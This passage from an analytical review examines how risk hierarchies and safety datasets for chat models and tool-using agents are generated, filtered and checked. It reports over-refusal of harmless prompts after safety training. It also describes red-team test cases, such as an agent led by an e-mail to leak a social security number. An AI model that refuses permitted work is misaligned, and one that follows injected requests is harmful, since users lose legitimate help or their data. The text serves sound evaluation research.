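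The last column, questions per descriptor, depends instead on how many questions the builders requested for each category. If all 1,693 descriptors had the same number of questions, each would have about 65, and Crime would have about 26,700 questions instead of 15,502, and Harm and Safety about 10,800 instead of 18,940. The actual category totals are closer together than that, although one category still has twice as many questions as another. Bringing the totals closer together made the number of questions per descriptor less equal, as in the example with branches of 40 and 5 leaves.

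### Sampling that favours under-used leaves

Within each category, HARM does aim for equal numbers. The program first flattens the tree into triples, each made up of an axis, a bucket and a descriptor. It then repeats one loop until the category has enough questions:

```
pool = seed questions
repeat until the category has enough questions:
    examples = draw some questions from pool
    triples  = draw some triples, favouring those with few questions so far
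    new      = ask GPT-3.5-turbo for questions about these triples,
               with the examples in the prompt
    add new to the dataset
    add new to pool
```

The sampling rule is less likely to draw a triple that already has many questions. In a simple version, the chance would be inversely proportional to the count, so a triple with 10 questions would be drawn four times as often as one with 40. Over thousands of draws, this evens out the counts.

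The rule evens out only the number of questions per triple, and only within a category, so Harm and Safety still has 115 questions per descriptor and Crime has 38. Large buckets also still get more questions than small ones. At the average rate, a bucket of 30 descriptors in Harm and Safety gets about 3,400 questions, while a typical misinformation bucket of four descriptors gets fewer than 300.

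The equal-sampling rule also treats every name as a separate subject. "Hopelessness" and "overwhelming feelings of hopelessness" each get a full share, so the dataset has about 230 questions on one feeling instead of 115. The number of questions on a subject therefore depends on how many names the generator listed for it.

The rule also doesn't check what the questions are about, so it counts a question towards the triple that prompted it even if the question is about something more common. AART's results suggest this can matter, since its random choice of regions and formats led to uneven output.

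### Generated questions as examples for new ones

The last line of the loop creates a feedback risk. The pool starts with human-written questions, taken from an earlier project because they contain one of the descriptors. If no human question matches a descriptor, GPT-4 writes the seed. Rare descriptors are the least likely to have a match, so the examples for unusual risks are partly model-written from the start.

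Every new question then joins the pool and can serve as an example for later ones. Suppose a category starts with 500 seeds and the program adds 15,500 questions. The original seeds make up only about 3% of the final pool. If the program draws examples evenly from the pool, most late prompts will contain no seeds.

A small preference of the generator can grow in this process. Suppose half of the seeds use a certain kind of scenario, such as a worried friend asking for advice. Each new question copies the scenario type of one example from the pool, except that when the example lacks the worried friend, the generator switches to it 10% of the time. If x is the share of the pool with this scenario, then:

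```
chance that a new question has it  = x + 0.1 × (1 − x)
share without it at pool size n    = 0.5 × (n / 500)^(−0.1)
```

The numbers in this example are invented. With a fixed pool of human seeds, x stays at 0.5 and 55% of the new questions have the worried friend. With feedback, x rises as the pool grows, and by 16,000 questions about 65% of all the new questions have the worried friend. The preference is the same in both cases, but feedback triples its effect, from 5 percentage points to 15. A stronger preference or a longer run would widen the gap.

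HARM has some protection against this because every prompt names new triples, which should keep the subjects varied. The risk therefore mainly concerns what the triples don't specify, such as who is asking, where and why. Errors can also spread, because a question that has drifted from its descriptor may become an example for other descriptors. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether late questions resemble each other more than early ones, so the size of the problem in HARM is unknown.

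A builder can reduce the risk with little effort by keeping the human seeds in a separate pool and including at least one in every prompt. SAGE-RT also feeds the model's earlier prompts back to it, but with instructions to write new ones that differ from them. This should slow the growth of a habit, at least for features that the model detects as repetitive.

### What the builders checked

In these projects, people mostly checked the questions or the answers, and seldom the categories. Bhardwaj and Poria had three experts label 400 question-answer pairs, and GPT-4's judgments of harmfulness matched the experts' more than 98% of the time. This supports their use of GPT-4 to judge answers but provides no evidence about the topics or subtopics.

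Radharapu and colleagues reviewed 120 AART prompts and judged 92.5% of them to be of good quality. The prompts referred to the assigned crime in 99.2% of cases, to the region in 96.7% and to the format in 85%. This is a useful test of the writing step, but it doesn't check whether the assigned topics belong in the risk category.

They also compared AART with older datasets by counting keywords. A keyword for a crime or harm appeared in 38.4% of AART's prompts, in 21% of those from an earlier automated method that they adapted to the same task, and in at most about 10% of those in four existing datasets. But the keywords came from the same list that had guided AART's prompts. Bribery wasn't on the list, for example, so questions about it in other datasets would not have counted.

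Zhang and colleagues checked HARM's categories against the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset with human labels. In a manual review, they found 12 of the 14 in HARM's upper three levels and related entries for the other two. This suggests that HARM has no large gaps, but a tree with 274 buckets can easily cover 14 broad categories. The review also only looked for BeaverTails categories in HARM, so it does not show whether HARM's own entries are in the right places.

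A hierarchy's measured coverage can vary widely depending on which outside list it is compared with. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compares a newer hierarchy of agent risks with three lists from OWASP, an organisation for software security. The hierarchy covers 8 of 10 items on one list (80%), 8 of 17 on another (47%) and 6 of 10 on the third (60%). Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the hierarchy is meant for filters that check one message at a time.

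The comparison with the 148 self-harm prompts in BeaverTails, described earlier, has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues assigned those prompts to HARM's 89 self-harm descriptors through keyword matching and manual review. Even 148 prompts spread at random would leave about 17 descriptors empty, though the real prompts were much more concentrated than that. HARM has roughly 10,000 self-harm questions spread evenly over the same descriptors, so it was bound to cover them well. The comparison also can't reveal any form of self-harm that both BeaverTails and GPT-4 left out.

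Zhang and colleagues used HARM questions to find 3,808 unsafe answers from a chat model called Zephyr. They added these questions, with better answers, to about 62,000 existing training examples and retrained the model. The new version gave safer answers on BeaverTails and another outside test set, but it refused 16% of harmless prompts in a separate test, up from 2.8%. The questions helped find and correct unsafe behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the training with questions from a smaller or differently divided tree, so the gain may have little to do with how GPT-4 divided the categories.

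## Reports from builders of safety data for tool-using agents

A subcategory such as "disclosure of medical details" can be turned directly into a chat question, but an agent task also needs tools that can access the details and share them. Builders of agent data therefore combine the risk hierarchy with a list of tools. When they add the tools affects which subcategories the model lists, and filtering out unsuitable tasks changes the mix of risks that remains.

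### Where the tools come in

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing agents that takes each agent's tools into account at the first expansion. People choose broad risk categories, and a model lists the "risk outcomes" in each category that the agent being tested could cause with its tools. Under "leak private information", for example, one outcome might be a leaked password. The model then writes test cases for each outcome. A test case includes the user's request, any content the agent will read along the way, and the tool calls that would lead to the harm.

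A hierarchy made this way is specific to one agent. The same category has different subcategories for an e-mail assistant and a travel booker, and each hierarchy should leave out outcomes that the agent's tools couldn't cause. Two agents' scores in the same category may be hard to compare because they are based on different leaves.

SIRAJ also writes its test cases in sequence. For each new case, the model is shown the earlier cases for the same outcome and must use a different series of tool calls or a different source of danger. In one case, a user asks the agent to e-mail a social security number to a friend, and in the next, the request for the number arrives in an e-mail. On 16 test agents, Zhou and colleagues report about 2.5 times the diversity of risk outcomes and twice the diversity of tool calls that simpler methods achieved. But because the model is shown earlier cases for only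 one outcome, "leak a password" and "leak company credentials" could both end up with the same task. Diversity can also rise because outcomes drift out of their category, so the gain is weak evidence of better coverage unless somebody also checks that the outcomes are relevant.

*SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human-made list of ten risk types, such as financial loss and data loss, and pairs them with tools before the model writes anything. The pipeline was first called AutoSafe, but the later version of the paper (2026) calls it SafeAgent. Its threat model has three parts: the outcome is the harm, the trigger is the unsafe action that causes it, and the scenario is the request and the history of steps that lead the agent to that action.

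To turn outcomes into scenarios, they form groups of tools and match each group with the harms it could cause. For example, a command-line terminal alone can lead to data loss, a terminal and a social media account can lead to a privacy leak, and a terminal and a banking tool can lead to financial loss. A model writes ten instructions for each pairing, including ordinary ones, ones that leave out important details, and malicious ones. An agent then tries to carry out each instruction with simulated tools, for at most 15 steps. When an evaluator model first judges an action unsafe, they save the request and the steps before that action as a scenario. The resulting dataset has over 600 scenarios.

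*AgentAlign* introduces tools only after the categories are complete. Zhang and colleagues had 64 subcategories and a list of 42 general tool functions, such as sending an e-mail or managing files. For each subcategory, they asked a model for two or three sequences of one to five functions that could be used to cause that kind of harm. People removed the illogical and impractical sequences, leaving 240. A program then replaced each function with a specific tool, and a model wrote tasks for the resulting sequences, five at a time.

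The 240 sequences amount to just under four per subcategory, and the prompt allowed several subcategories to share a sequence. Tasks from subcategories that share one may differ in subject but follow the same steps. There are 86 tools for the 42 functions, or about two per function, so a typical three-step sequence has around eight versions with different tools. These versions add little variety, because a task that uses one search engine instead of another still tests much the same risk.

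The table compares these three projects with four introduced earlier. VERA is the system in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*.

| Project | Fixed by people | Filled by a model | Checks and discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentAlign | 8 categories and 64 subcategories selected from HARM; 42 tool functions | Tool sequences, tasks | People drop implausible sequences; models drop mild or unworkable tasks |
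| SIRAJ | Risk categories, the agent's tools | Risk outcomes, test cases | Each new case must differ from earlier ones for the same outcome |
| SafeAgent | 10 risk types, groups of tools | Instructions, histories of steps | Only histories that end in an unsafe action count |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | 16 subcategories, 7 full examples for each | 100 candidate scenarios for each | 40 of every 100 candidates dropped |
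| VERA | Starting search terms, rules for changing the tree | The tree, with 124 risk leaves; test goals | 39,078 goals cut to 1,600 cases |
| AgentDoG | Lists of 8, 14 and 10 categories | Agent sessions | About 48% of sessions dropped |
| ATBench | The same three lists | Agent sessions | Models filter; people correct the labels |

### Categories inherited from an earlier model

AgentAlign's 64 subcategories come from HARM. GPT-4 had largely filled HARM's categories, apart from the bias branch. Zhang and colleagues selected the parts that involve carrying out an action, so categories that GPT-4 filled for a set of chat questions helped shape a dataset for agents.

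The new list shares some patterns with HARM's. It contains both blackmail and extortion, and both drug trafficking and controlled substances. "Privacy invasion" is a subcategory of privacy, and "database breaching" under privacy overlaps with "system intrusion" under cyber crime. Near-synonyms matter more here than in HARM because two entries make up 3% of this list of 64, but less than 0.1% of HARM's 2,255 descriptors.

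The selection also made the categories more even in size. HARM's branches varied greatly, but six of AgentAlign's eight categories have exactly eight subcategories, one has seven and one has nine. Such even sizes suggest a target number, as they did in the three buckets of HARM's self-harm axis, and meeting a target would mean padding some categories and trimming others. Self-harm may be one of the padded ones, since "dangerous piercing" and "extreme body modification" are two of its seven subcategories. It has no counterpart to HARM's large group of emotional harms, which makes sense in a list of actions.

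A more serious consequence is that the subcategories omit harm the user doesn't intend. HARM sorts what people might ask a chat model about, and AgentAlign's harmful tasks are all requests from a user who wants something harmful. None of the 64 subcategories covers an agent that deletes the wrong folder or sends a caterer the whole staff spreadsheet. SafeAgent's ten types include data loss and property damage, and the user means no harm in 72% of the 50 scenarios in its own test set. AgentAlign was meant to address misuse, so the omission is a fault only if someone later treats the subcategories as covering agent risks in general. The agreement between HARM and AgentAlign would then look like support from two sources, although one was copied from the other.

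Omitting a risk category from the training data may do less damage than expected, because safe behaviour can apparently carry over from one type of harm to another. Zhou and colleagues removed two of SafeAgent's ten risk types from the training data and tested the models on those two. The models did 28% better than untrained ones and only 2.3% to 3.6% worse on average than models trained on all ten. AgentAlign's training also made models refuse more harassment tasks, although harassment isn't one of its eight categories and appears only through subcategories such as cyberstalking and doxing.

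But the test with two missing types is an easy one, because the same pipeline wrote the training and test scenarios with the same kinds of tools, and only the type of harm was new. An office assistant that has learned to refuse fraud may still copy too much of a spreadsheet into an e-mail, because the right response there is to do the job with less data.

### Tasks that come out too mild

A generator asked for a harmful task may write a harmless one. Zhang and colleagues say this may happen because the model fails to follow the instruction or because its safety training interferes. This is category drift in a predictable direction, towards the harmless. The leaves about treaties and recovery in SAGE-RT may be an earlier example at the level of categories. The opposite also happens in AgentAlign. The builders use the same tool sequences to write tasks meant to be harmless, and some of those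 turn out to be harmful.

They use a second model to check the tasks, with different standards for harmful and harmless ones. A task meant to be harmful passes only if its harmful intent is clear and explicit, while one meant to be harmless fails if it shows any of a long list of warning signs. Doubtful tasks therefore tend to drop out of both sets, which gives the trained model a clearer boundary to learn.

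The check detects softening but misses other kinds of drift. The checking model receives only the task's text, without its category, and labels it "harmful" or "benign". A task about identity theft therefore passes even if the generator was supposed to write about investment fraud.

The rule also favours blatant harm, and a later step reinforces this. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model with strong safety training, writes the refusals for the dataset, and the builders discard any harmful task that it carries out instead. The remaining harmful tasks are ones that one model classed as explicit and another already refuses. Subcategories in which the harm depends on context probably lose the most tasks. For example, a request to track somebody's location can come from a stalker or a parent, and a short task may not make clear which.

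SafeAgent keeps a scenario only when the agent does something unsafe, which is the opposite of AgentAlign's filter. Suppose a generator writes 100 tasks about wire fraud and 100 about location tracking, and a model safely handles 90 of the first group and 40 of the second. A filter like AgentAlign's keeps those 90 and 40, so most of the dataset is about wire fraud. A filter like SafeAgent's keeps the other 10 and 60, so most of the dataset is about location tracking. Both filters are reasonable, because AgentAlign collects good refusals to imitate and SafeAgent collects mistakes to correct. But they produce very different datasets from the same tree, and both datasets depend on which model the builder used.

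Rejection rates for each category would show such shifts, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any, either for the tool sequences or for the tasks. SafeAgent's published settings give a rough idea of its losses. The builders generated 500 training instructions and set the number of histories per instruction at five, which allows up to 2,500 scenarios, about four times as many as the dataset contains. Runs without an unsafe action may explain much of the difference.

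The final shares of the risk categories in SafeAgent's own test set are moderately uneven. Financial loss has 16.4% of the labels, computer security 12.7%, and ethics and morality 7.3%. These percentages fit a total of 55 labels on the 50 scenarios. If so, a score for ethics and morality would be based on only four cases, compared with nine for financial loss.

Three annotators checked 50 harmful and 50 harmless tasks from AgentAlign's finished set for logical flaws and for failure to reflect the intended category. By majority vote, 93% passed, and 88% passed unanimously. With a sample of 100, the true majority-vote pass rate could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. Fifty harmful tasks also can't cover 64 subcategories, so the check can't show where drift is concentrated. The annotators saw only tasks that had passed the filters, so the check doesn't measure how often the generator made mistakes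 before filtering.

AgentAlign worked well as training data. Zhang and colleagues trained three small open models on it and tested them on AgentHarm, a human-written set of 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. The models refused between 0% and 53% of the harmful tasks before training, and between 80% and 89% afterwards. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from below 1% to between 3% and 13%. Zhou and colleagues report that SafeAgent's training raised the safety scores of four open models by 45% on average. Like HARM's builders, neither team compared different hierarchies, so the gains can't be credited to the choice of categories.

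### Equal numbers in every category

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* uses a quota to give each of its 16 subcategories the same number of scenarios. For each subcategory, experts wrote seven complete scenarios, which guided GPT-5.4 in writing 100 candidates. Sixty of those candidates passed a filter and were added to the experts' seven, giving 67 scenarios per subcategory and 1,072 in total.

Because the quota fixes the rejection rate at 40% everywhere, the rate can't show which subcategories the generator handled poorly. In one subcategory, 95 of the 100 candidates may have been usable, and the filter had to reject many of them. In another, only 62 may have been usable, and the filter had to accept nearly all of them. Both would end up with 60 scenarios. The number of usable candidates before the cut would be much more informative than the number after it.

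Equal counts make the scores for different subcategories about equally precise if the scenarios are equally varied. With 67 unrelated scenarios, a failure rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. But if the 67 scenarios in one subcategory are variations on 12 situations, and an agent behaves the same way in every variation of a situation, the margin is about 28 points, as it would be with 12 unrelated scenarios.

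The selection reduces repetition to some extent by also limiting the number of scenarios with similar settings, themes or tool use. The seven examples should reduce drift by keeping the candidates close to the intended risk, but they also make repetition more likely, because each has to inspire eight or nine of the scenarios that are kept. Scenarios with different settings can still repeat the same mistake, such as an agent trusting an outdated summary in a hospital and another doing so in a building office.

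A builder could measure the remaining variety with the collision method described earlier. The 67 scenarios form 2,211 pairs. If people checked a random sample of these pairs and found that 3% described essentially the same situation twice, the effective number of situations would be about 33. Repeating this for all 16 subcategories would show whether those with equal numbers of scenarios are equally varied.

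Two annotators rated 160 of these generated scenarios, ten per subcategory, on whether the risk label was correct, whether the scenario was realistic and whether the tools suited it. A judgment counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3 out of 5, and 307 of the 320 judgments (95.9%) passed. Mismatches between a scenario and its assigned risk were among the most common problems. The annotators took the ten scenarios for each subcategory in the order the filter had kept them. If that order reflects the filter's scores, the sample contains the highest-scoring scenarios rather than typical ones.

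The figures also imply that the two annotators never failed the same scenario. They gave 13 failing judgments in total and disagreed on 13 of the 160 scenarios. Each disagreement includes exactly one failing judgment, so the disagreements account for all 13. The reported agreement of 91.9% is no better than chance for two people who pass nearly everything. The check therefore supports the claim that most scenarios are acceptable, but it doesn't establish which ones have drifted or how many.

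### A search for sparse branches

VERA is the only one of these projects that looks for gaps while the tree is growing. It takes its risks from research papers instead of asking a model to list them from memory. The procedure for the risk tree runs roughly as follows:

```
start with a few broad search terms
repeat until the search budget runs out:
    retrieve papers and extract the risks they describe
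    for each risk:
        if a node for it exists:        add the paper as evidence
        else if it has 5 or more
             papers or scenarios:       create a new leaf
    merge nodes that differ only in wording
    delete nodes that have lost all their evidence
    write new searches, aimed at sparse branches,
        unresolved concepts and new terms
```

After about 800 papers, the tree had 124 risk leaves. The rules address several faults in other hierarchies. Merging should remove duplicates that the chat datasets left in place, such as the four entries for identity theft in SAGE-RT. Requiring five papers or scenarios for a new leaf should keep out padding and stray ideas. But it may also delay adding a new risk described in only one or two papers, which is a drawback for a system meant to follow emerging risks.

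Targeting sparse branches in later searches is a sensible response to imbalance. If the tree has twelve leaves about credential theft and two about unwanted changes to records, the next searches focus on the second kind. The branch grows if the literature contains more examples. Otherwise, the five-source rule should stop the model from inventing leaves, and the branch justifiably stays small.

This works only for branches that already exist. The office hierarchy had no node for data left in a shared folder, so there was no sparse branch to draw attention to it. New terms in the papers may lead the search to a missing subject, but only if somebody has written about it. Most of the eight top-level groups in VERA's tree belong to computer security, including privilege escalation, malware and cyber attacks, and only one covers harmful output. This suggests that the literature favours security,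 and a search guided by this tree will mostly add detail about security risks.

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* doesn't test its search for sparse branches. It doesn't compare the tree with one grown without that search, or report which branches the search enlarged. A simple test would be to run the procedure twice on the same budget, once with targeted searches and once with general ones, and compare both trees with a list that experts made separately.

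Later steps could also undo any balance that the search achieved. VERA combines each risk with 77 attack methods and samples ten settings, such as e-mail or payments, for each pair. This gives 95,480 combinations, of which 39,078 (41%) remained as test goals after impossible or repetitive ones were removed. VERA then kept 1,600 executable cases, about 4% of the goals and an average of 13 per risk leaf. The paper doesn't report the number of cases per leaf or a rejection rate for any category. It describes the uneven distribution of retained runs over the tree as realistic variation. The unevenness could equally result from filtering, if some risks are easier to turn into working tests.

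### Mislabelled sessions under fixed lists

AgentDoG and ATBench sample from three fixed lists instead of expanding a hierarchy, so their mislabelled sessions can't be blamed on an expansion.

*AgentDoG* reports that about 52% of the sessions passed its quality checks. The rejected ones had missing turns, unreadable tool calls, incoherent content or a story that didn't match the assigned risk. The description of the data doesn't break down the failures by reason or the pass rate by category. The pass rate could vary widely, because the program draws from the three lists independently, and some of the 1,120 possible combinations must be hard to turn into a believable story. For example, if two equally sampled categories had pass rates of 80% and 24%, the average would still be 52%, but the first would end up with more than three times as many sessions as the second. *AgentDoG* did control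 the coverage of the categories, and it describes most as well represented, with some rare combinations kept on purpose.

*ATBench* has the most informative figure on drift. After rule-based checks and a model-based check that included the labels, five reviewers went through all 1,000 sessions. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict in only five sessions, but they made 165 corrections to the detailed labels in 129 of the roughly 500 unsafe sessions. About a quarter of the unsafe sessions therefore had at least one wrong detailed label after passing the automatic checks. Each unsafe session has three detailed labels, so about 11% of these labels were wrong.

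This error rate is higher than in the human checks of AgentAlign and ForesightSafety-SAGE, but the reviewers had a harder task. They had to choose the single best entry on each of three lists, while the other annotators only had to decide whether a task was an acceptable example of its category. Two labels were probably defensible in some of the 165 corrected cases. Even so, the result shows that a writing model can produce a convincing unsafe session and still fail to show the specific risk it was given.

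ATBench also casts doubt on using models to check such labels. When its builders asked GPT-5.4 to diagnose the unsafe sessions, it identified the right source of risk in 33.6% of cases, the right harm in 30.2% and the right type of failure in 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 types of failure would be right about 7% of the time. Confirming a proposed label is easier than choosing one from a list, and newer models may well do better. But a critic this weak at distinguishing neighbouring categories will miss many tasks that have drifted from their assigned category.

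ATBench's reviewers corrected the labels instead of discarding the sessions, and other builders could do the same. A task meant for one subcategory that ends up fitting another is often a good example of the second. Relabelling keeps the task, and the list of corrections shows which subcategories had tasks moved out of them and where those tasks went.

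## Model-made hierarchies compared with those of experts

HARM checked only whether its tree contained the categories on an outside list. A full comparison also looks for categories that appear only in the model's tree. To make one, researchers choose a subject for which experts have already published a hierarchy, have a model build its own, and match the two node by node. Expert nodes without a match are omissions, while unmatched model nodes are either mistakes or useful additions, and somebody has to judge which.

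Two projects involving Google researchers report results that seem to conflict. Davidson and colleagues found that 97% of a model's nodes were sound in subjects such as online harm. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 60% of an untuned model's entries satisfied human reviewers.

### Simula's expansion procedure

The expansion procedure described earlier is part of Davidson and colleagues' system, Simula. Suppose a builder wants data about the risks of language models. A model first reads the instructions and proposes factors that should vary across the data, perhaps the type of risk, kind of user and text format. The builder or a model accepts or rejects each factor, and each accepted factor becomes the root of its own tree.

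For the root "type of risk", one answer might list privacy, misinformation and misuse, and another might list misinformation, bias and data leaks. The critic might then merge "data leaks" into "privacy" and add environmental harm, which no answer had listed. The critic therefore generates categories as well as filtering them, but it is the same model that wrote the answers, so it will probably miss many of the same risks.

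The plan for the next level might require each child to name one concrete way the harm occurs. Writing this plan is the only step in which the model is given a whole level at once. It could detect that identity theft appears under both "privacy" and "misuse", but the plan only guides the next level and doesn't delete anything.

### How Davidson and colleagues scored the hierarchies

A judge model read the expert's hierarchy and the generated one, and sorted the nodes of both into four classes. A node could be good with a match in the other hierarchy, good without a match, redundant (a duplicate within its own hierarchy), or bad, which covers irrelevant, poorly defined and misplaced nodes. The scores follow from the counts:

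```
completeness = good expert nodes with a match / all good expert nodes
soundness    = good model nodes / all model nodes
novelty      = good model nodes without a match / all good expert nodes
coverage     = completeness + novelty
```

Omissions lower completeness. Drift and duplication both lower soundness, so a soundness score can't distinguish between them. None of the scores measures branch imbalance. Completeness also excludes expert nodes that the judge considers bad, so the model isn't penalized for missing them.

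Coverage is easy to misread because it also counts good nodes that the experts didn't list. A model that finds 20 of 30 expert nodes and adds 40 good ones has a coverage of 2.0, even though it missed a third of the expert nodes.

Davidson and colleagues compared Simula with a simpler expansion that had no generator-critic loop, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. Three of their six subjects are "conceptual": experts can reasonably divide them in different ways. The other three are "grounded" in scientific classifications. The researchers assumed that a model has nothing valid to add to these classifications, so they did not calculate coverage for them.

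| Expert hierarchy | Completeness, simple | Completeness, Simula | Soundness, simple | Soundness, Simula | Coverage, simple | Coverage, Simula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online harmful content | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.61 |
| Risks of language models | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 2.41 |
| Animal phyla and classes | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.93 | – | – |
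| Chemical elements | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Minerals | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.34 | – | – |

### What Simula's scores show

On average, the full procedure raised completeness for the conceptual hierarchies from 0.50 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.83 to 1.72, while soundness was 0.97 with or without it. Two of these hierarchies concern risk. The reference for online harm comes from *A Unified Taxonomy of Harmful Content* (Banko, MacKeen and Ray, 2020), and the reference for language models is a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, with six areas such as misinformation harms and malicious uses. The logical fallacies hierarchy accounts for much of the rise in average coverage. For the two risk hierarchies alone, coverage rose from 0.92 to 1.37.

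The scores for language-model risks are consistent with a reference hierarchy of 30 nodes. If that is the right number, the simple expansion found 14 of them and added 11 good nodes of its own, while Simula found 26 and added 8. The gain is large, but each reference node changes the score by more than 3 percentage points, so another run could give a noticeably different score.

A longer list will usually match more expert nodes, which explains part of the gain elsewhere. For fallacies, Simula produced 3.7 times as many good nodes as the simple expansion, but completeness rose by a factor of only 1.6. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from software engineering. It tested two methods in which a model builds categories from documents such as bug reports. For one subject, the first method produced 3.3 times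 as many nodes as the experts, despite instructions to match the size of their hierarchy, and recovered 96% of the expert categories on a measure that gives credit for similar wording. The second kept close to the experts' size and recovered 79%. In another subject, the first method also did well with slightly fewer nodes than the experts, so size isn't the whole explanation.

The chemical elements give the best evidence about why nodes go missing. The simple expansion missed more than a fifth of that hierarchy, although any current model can surely name all the elements. So some omissions are items the model could have listed, and repeated requests with a critic nearly eliminated them. For animals, the same method raised completeness only from 0.35 to 0.46, perhaps because the model lacked the knowledge to list the obscure classes. People building risk data can't easily tell which of these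 causes explains the gaps in a branch.

The generator's familiarity with published work probably helped with the risk subjects too. All of the references were public before Davidson and colleagues ran the tests, and the Weidinger taxonomy is widely cited, so the generator may have partly recalled it. Nakashima and colleagues used only papers from 2024 onwards as references to reduce this problem. For a new kind of agent, there is no well-known published hierarchy to recall, so the generated one could be less complete.

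The comparison also doesn't show which part of Simula accounts for the result, because the full procedure adds repeated proposals, the critic and the plan together. A builder who can use only one of them can't tell from this comparison which to choose.

### NodeSyn's expansion and its human reviewers

NodeSyn, called NodeSynth in an earlier version, uses a three-level hierarchy to make test questions for models. One example path runs from "cultural representation" to heritage, then culinary traditions, then recipes. Rashid and colleagues ask a general model for the first two levels. They define the subject in the prompt and tell the model to keep adding categories until it has covered every significant aspect. Experts then correct the result.

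Eleven researchers reviewed the first two levels of the model's hierarchy for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance. Three reviewers assessed each sample, and the majority decided. Rashid and colleagues report agreement of at least 90% and conclude that these levels are reliable. But experts had refined the hierarchy before this review, so the figure partly reflects their corrections. The figure also measures how often reviewers agreed, not how many entries they approved.

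At the third level, the reviewers disagreed significantly. Rashid and colleagues don't quantify the disagreement, but it was serious enough for them to give up on manual annotation for each new test. The request itself may have contributed, because it asks for the three keywords "most related" to a topic, and many words can be related to a topic without being subtypes of it. If ten keywords suit "culinary traditions" equally well and two experts each pick three at random, they will share fewer than one on average, even though neither has made a mistake.

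Asking for the top three keywords also tends to produce the most typical ideas. Every topic gets three, so the branches look balanced at this level, but a topic with twenty important subtypes loses at least seventeen of them.

To improve the third level, Rashid and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means that they trained it further on examples of the output they wanted. They used 2,576 instances written by experts, in five languages, and set aside a tenth for testing. They then compared the model's third-level terms with the experts' terms using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared terms by the number of different terms in the two lists combined:

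```
model:   recipes, spices, festivals
experts: recipes, spices, table manners
shared terms: 2    different terms in total: 4
Jaccard similarity = 2 / 4 = 0.5
```

The average rose from 0.54 to 0.70. Rashid and colleagues treat these scores as lower bounds, because a good term gets no credit if it is worded differently. Yet even 0.54 is high for a free choice of words, since two random lists of three would average only 0.20 in the example with ten equally good keywords. Perhaps most topics have a few obvious keywords, or the experts began with lists that a model had drafted. Either way, the rise shows that the tuned model chooses terms more like these particular experts', not that the experts' three terms were the most important ones.

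The human test is more informative. Four reviewers with knowledge of the field rated hierarchies for 531 topics in education and culture, without knowing which model had produced them. They started with the first level and rated each further level only if the one before it was acceptable. A hierarchy got the top mark only if the labels at every level were specific, relevant, diverse and free of repetition. Average accuracy was 60% for the original model and 88% for the tuned one. Rashid and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better third-level terms, but the scores are for whole hierarchies, not individual levels.

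The test covered subjects that were well represented in the training data, with 493 instances between them. Some safety categories had very few instances, such as harassment with 19 and sexual content with 21, compared with 327 for health advice. Testing on a tenth of the harassment instances would leave about two cases, so these results don't show whether the tuned model divides harassment into subcategories well.

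### Why one study reports 97% and the other 60%

The two figures measure different things:

| | Simula | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Online harm, language-model risks, fallacies | Education and culture |
| Depth | About two levels in the risk references | Three levels |
| Unit | One node | A whole entry, from first to third level |
| Standard | Relevant, well defined, well placed, no duplicate | Top mark at every level |
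| Judge | A model from the generator's family | Four people |
| Score without critic or tuning | 97% | 60% |

Much of the gap arises because one figure counts single labels and the other counts whole entries. Suppose an entry has one label at the first level, one at the second and three at the third, and passes only if all five do. If each label passes independently 90% of the time, the entry passes about 60% of the time. The gap per label is then between 97% and 90%. If the first two levels match Simula's 97% per label, each third-level label passes about 86% of the time.

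Depth probably explains much of the remaining difference between the Simula and NodeSyn results. Both risk references in the Simula test have two levels, broad categories and more specific types, and NodeSyn's reviewers were also mostly satisfied at those levels. Simula's soundness score therefore provides little evidence about the narrow third-level nodes from which builders write tasks.

Disagreement also increases at the deeper levels of hierarchies written by experts. Nakashima and colleagues had three models independently sort documents into the categories of each hierarchy, and measured their agreement with a chance-corrected statistic on which 1 is perfect. From the top level to the deepest, agreement fell by an average of 0.08 for hierarchies written by experts, and by 0.06 and 0.11 for the two automated methods. They measured how consistently annotators could use the categories,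 whereas NodeSyn's reviewers judged the categories themselves. Still, reviewers would probably also disagree about the third level if experts wrote the hierarchy.

Ratings also depend on the judge's standard and the subject. A judge looking for bad nodes will pass "cultural issues" under "education" because it is relevant, while a reviewer looking for specific terms may mark it down. It is also hard to show that a plausible harm doesn't belong in a list of harms. Simula's judge rejected two-thirds of the mineral nodes but none of the language-model risks from either method. Those risks may all have been good, but a test that every node passes can't detect small differences in quality.

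The remaining difference is the judge, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge came from the same model family as their generator. They also acknowledge that models tend to prefer model-written text, but point out that they asked the judge whether nodes matched or fitted, never which version it preferred. That should help, but if the judge and generator would put the same things under "misinformation", the judge may still approve a drifted node.

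Nakashima and colleagues tested judges more thoroughly. Two people and five models rated 11 hierarchies on criteria such as overlap and balance. The two people agreed with each other at 0.59 on a chance-corrected scale. Three of the models agreed with them at 0.52 to 0.71, but one scored 0.12 to 0.19 and another fell below zero. On a five-point scale, the three better judges rated hierarchies from one automated method almost the same as the experts' hierarchies and those from the other nearly a full point lower, so they didn't automatically favour model-made hierarchies. A model can therefore be a reasonable judge, but a builder has to check each model against people first. Davidson and colleagues report no such check for their node labels.

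The builder of a three-level risk hierarchy can expect mostly relevant categories at the first two levels, so reviewers should spend more of their time checking the third for drift and vague terms. When looking for missing nodes, they should still focus most on the first level.

### Experts leave things out too

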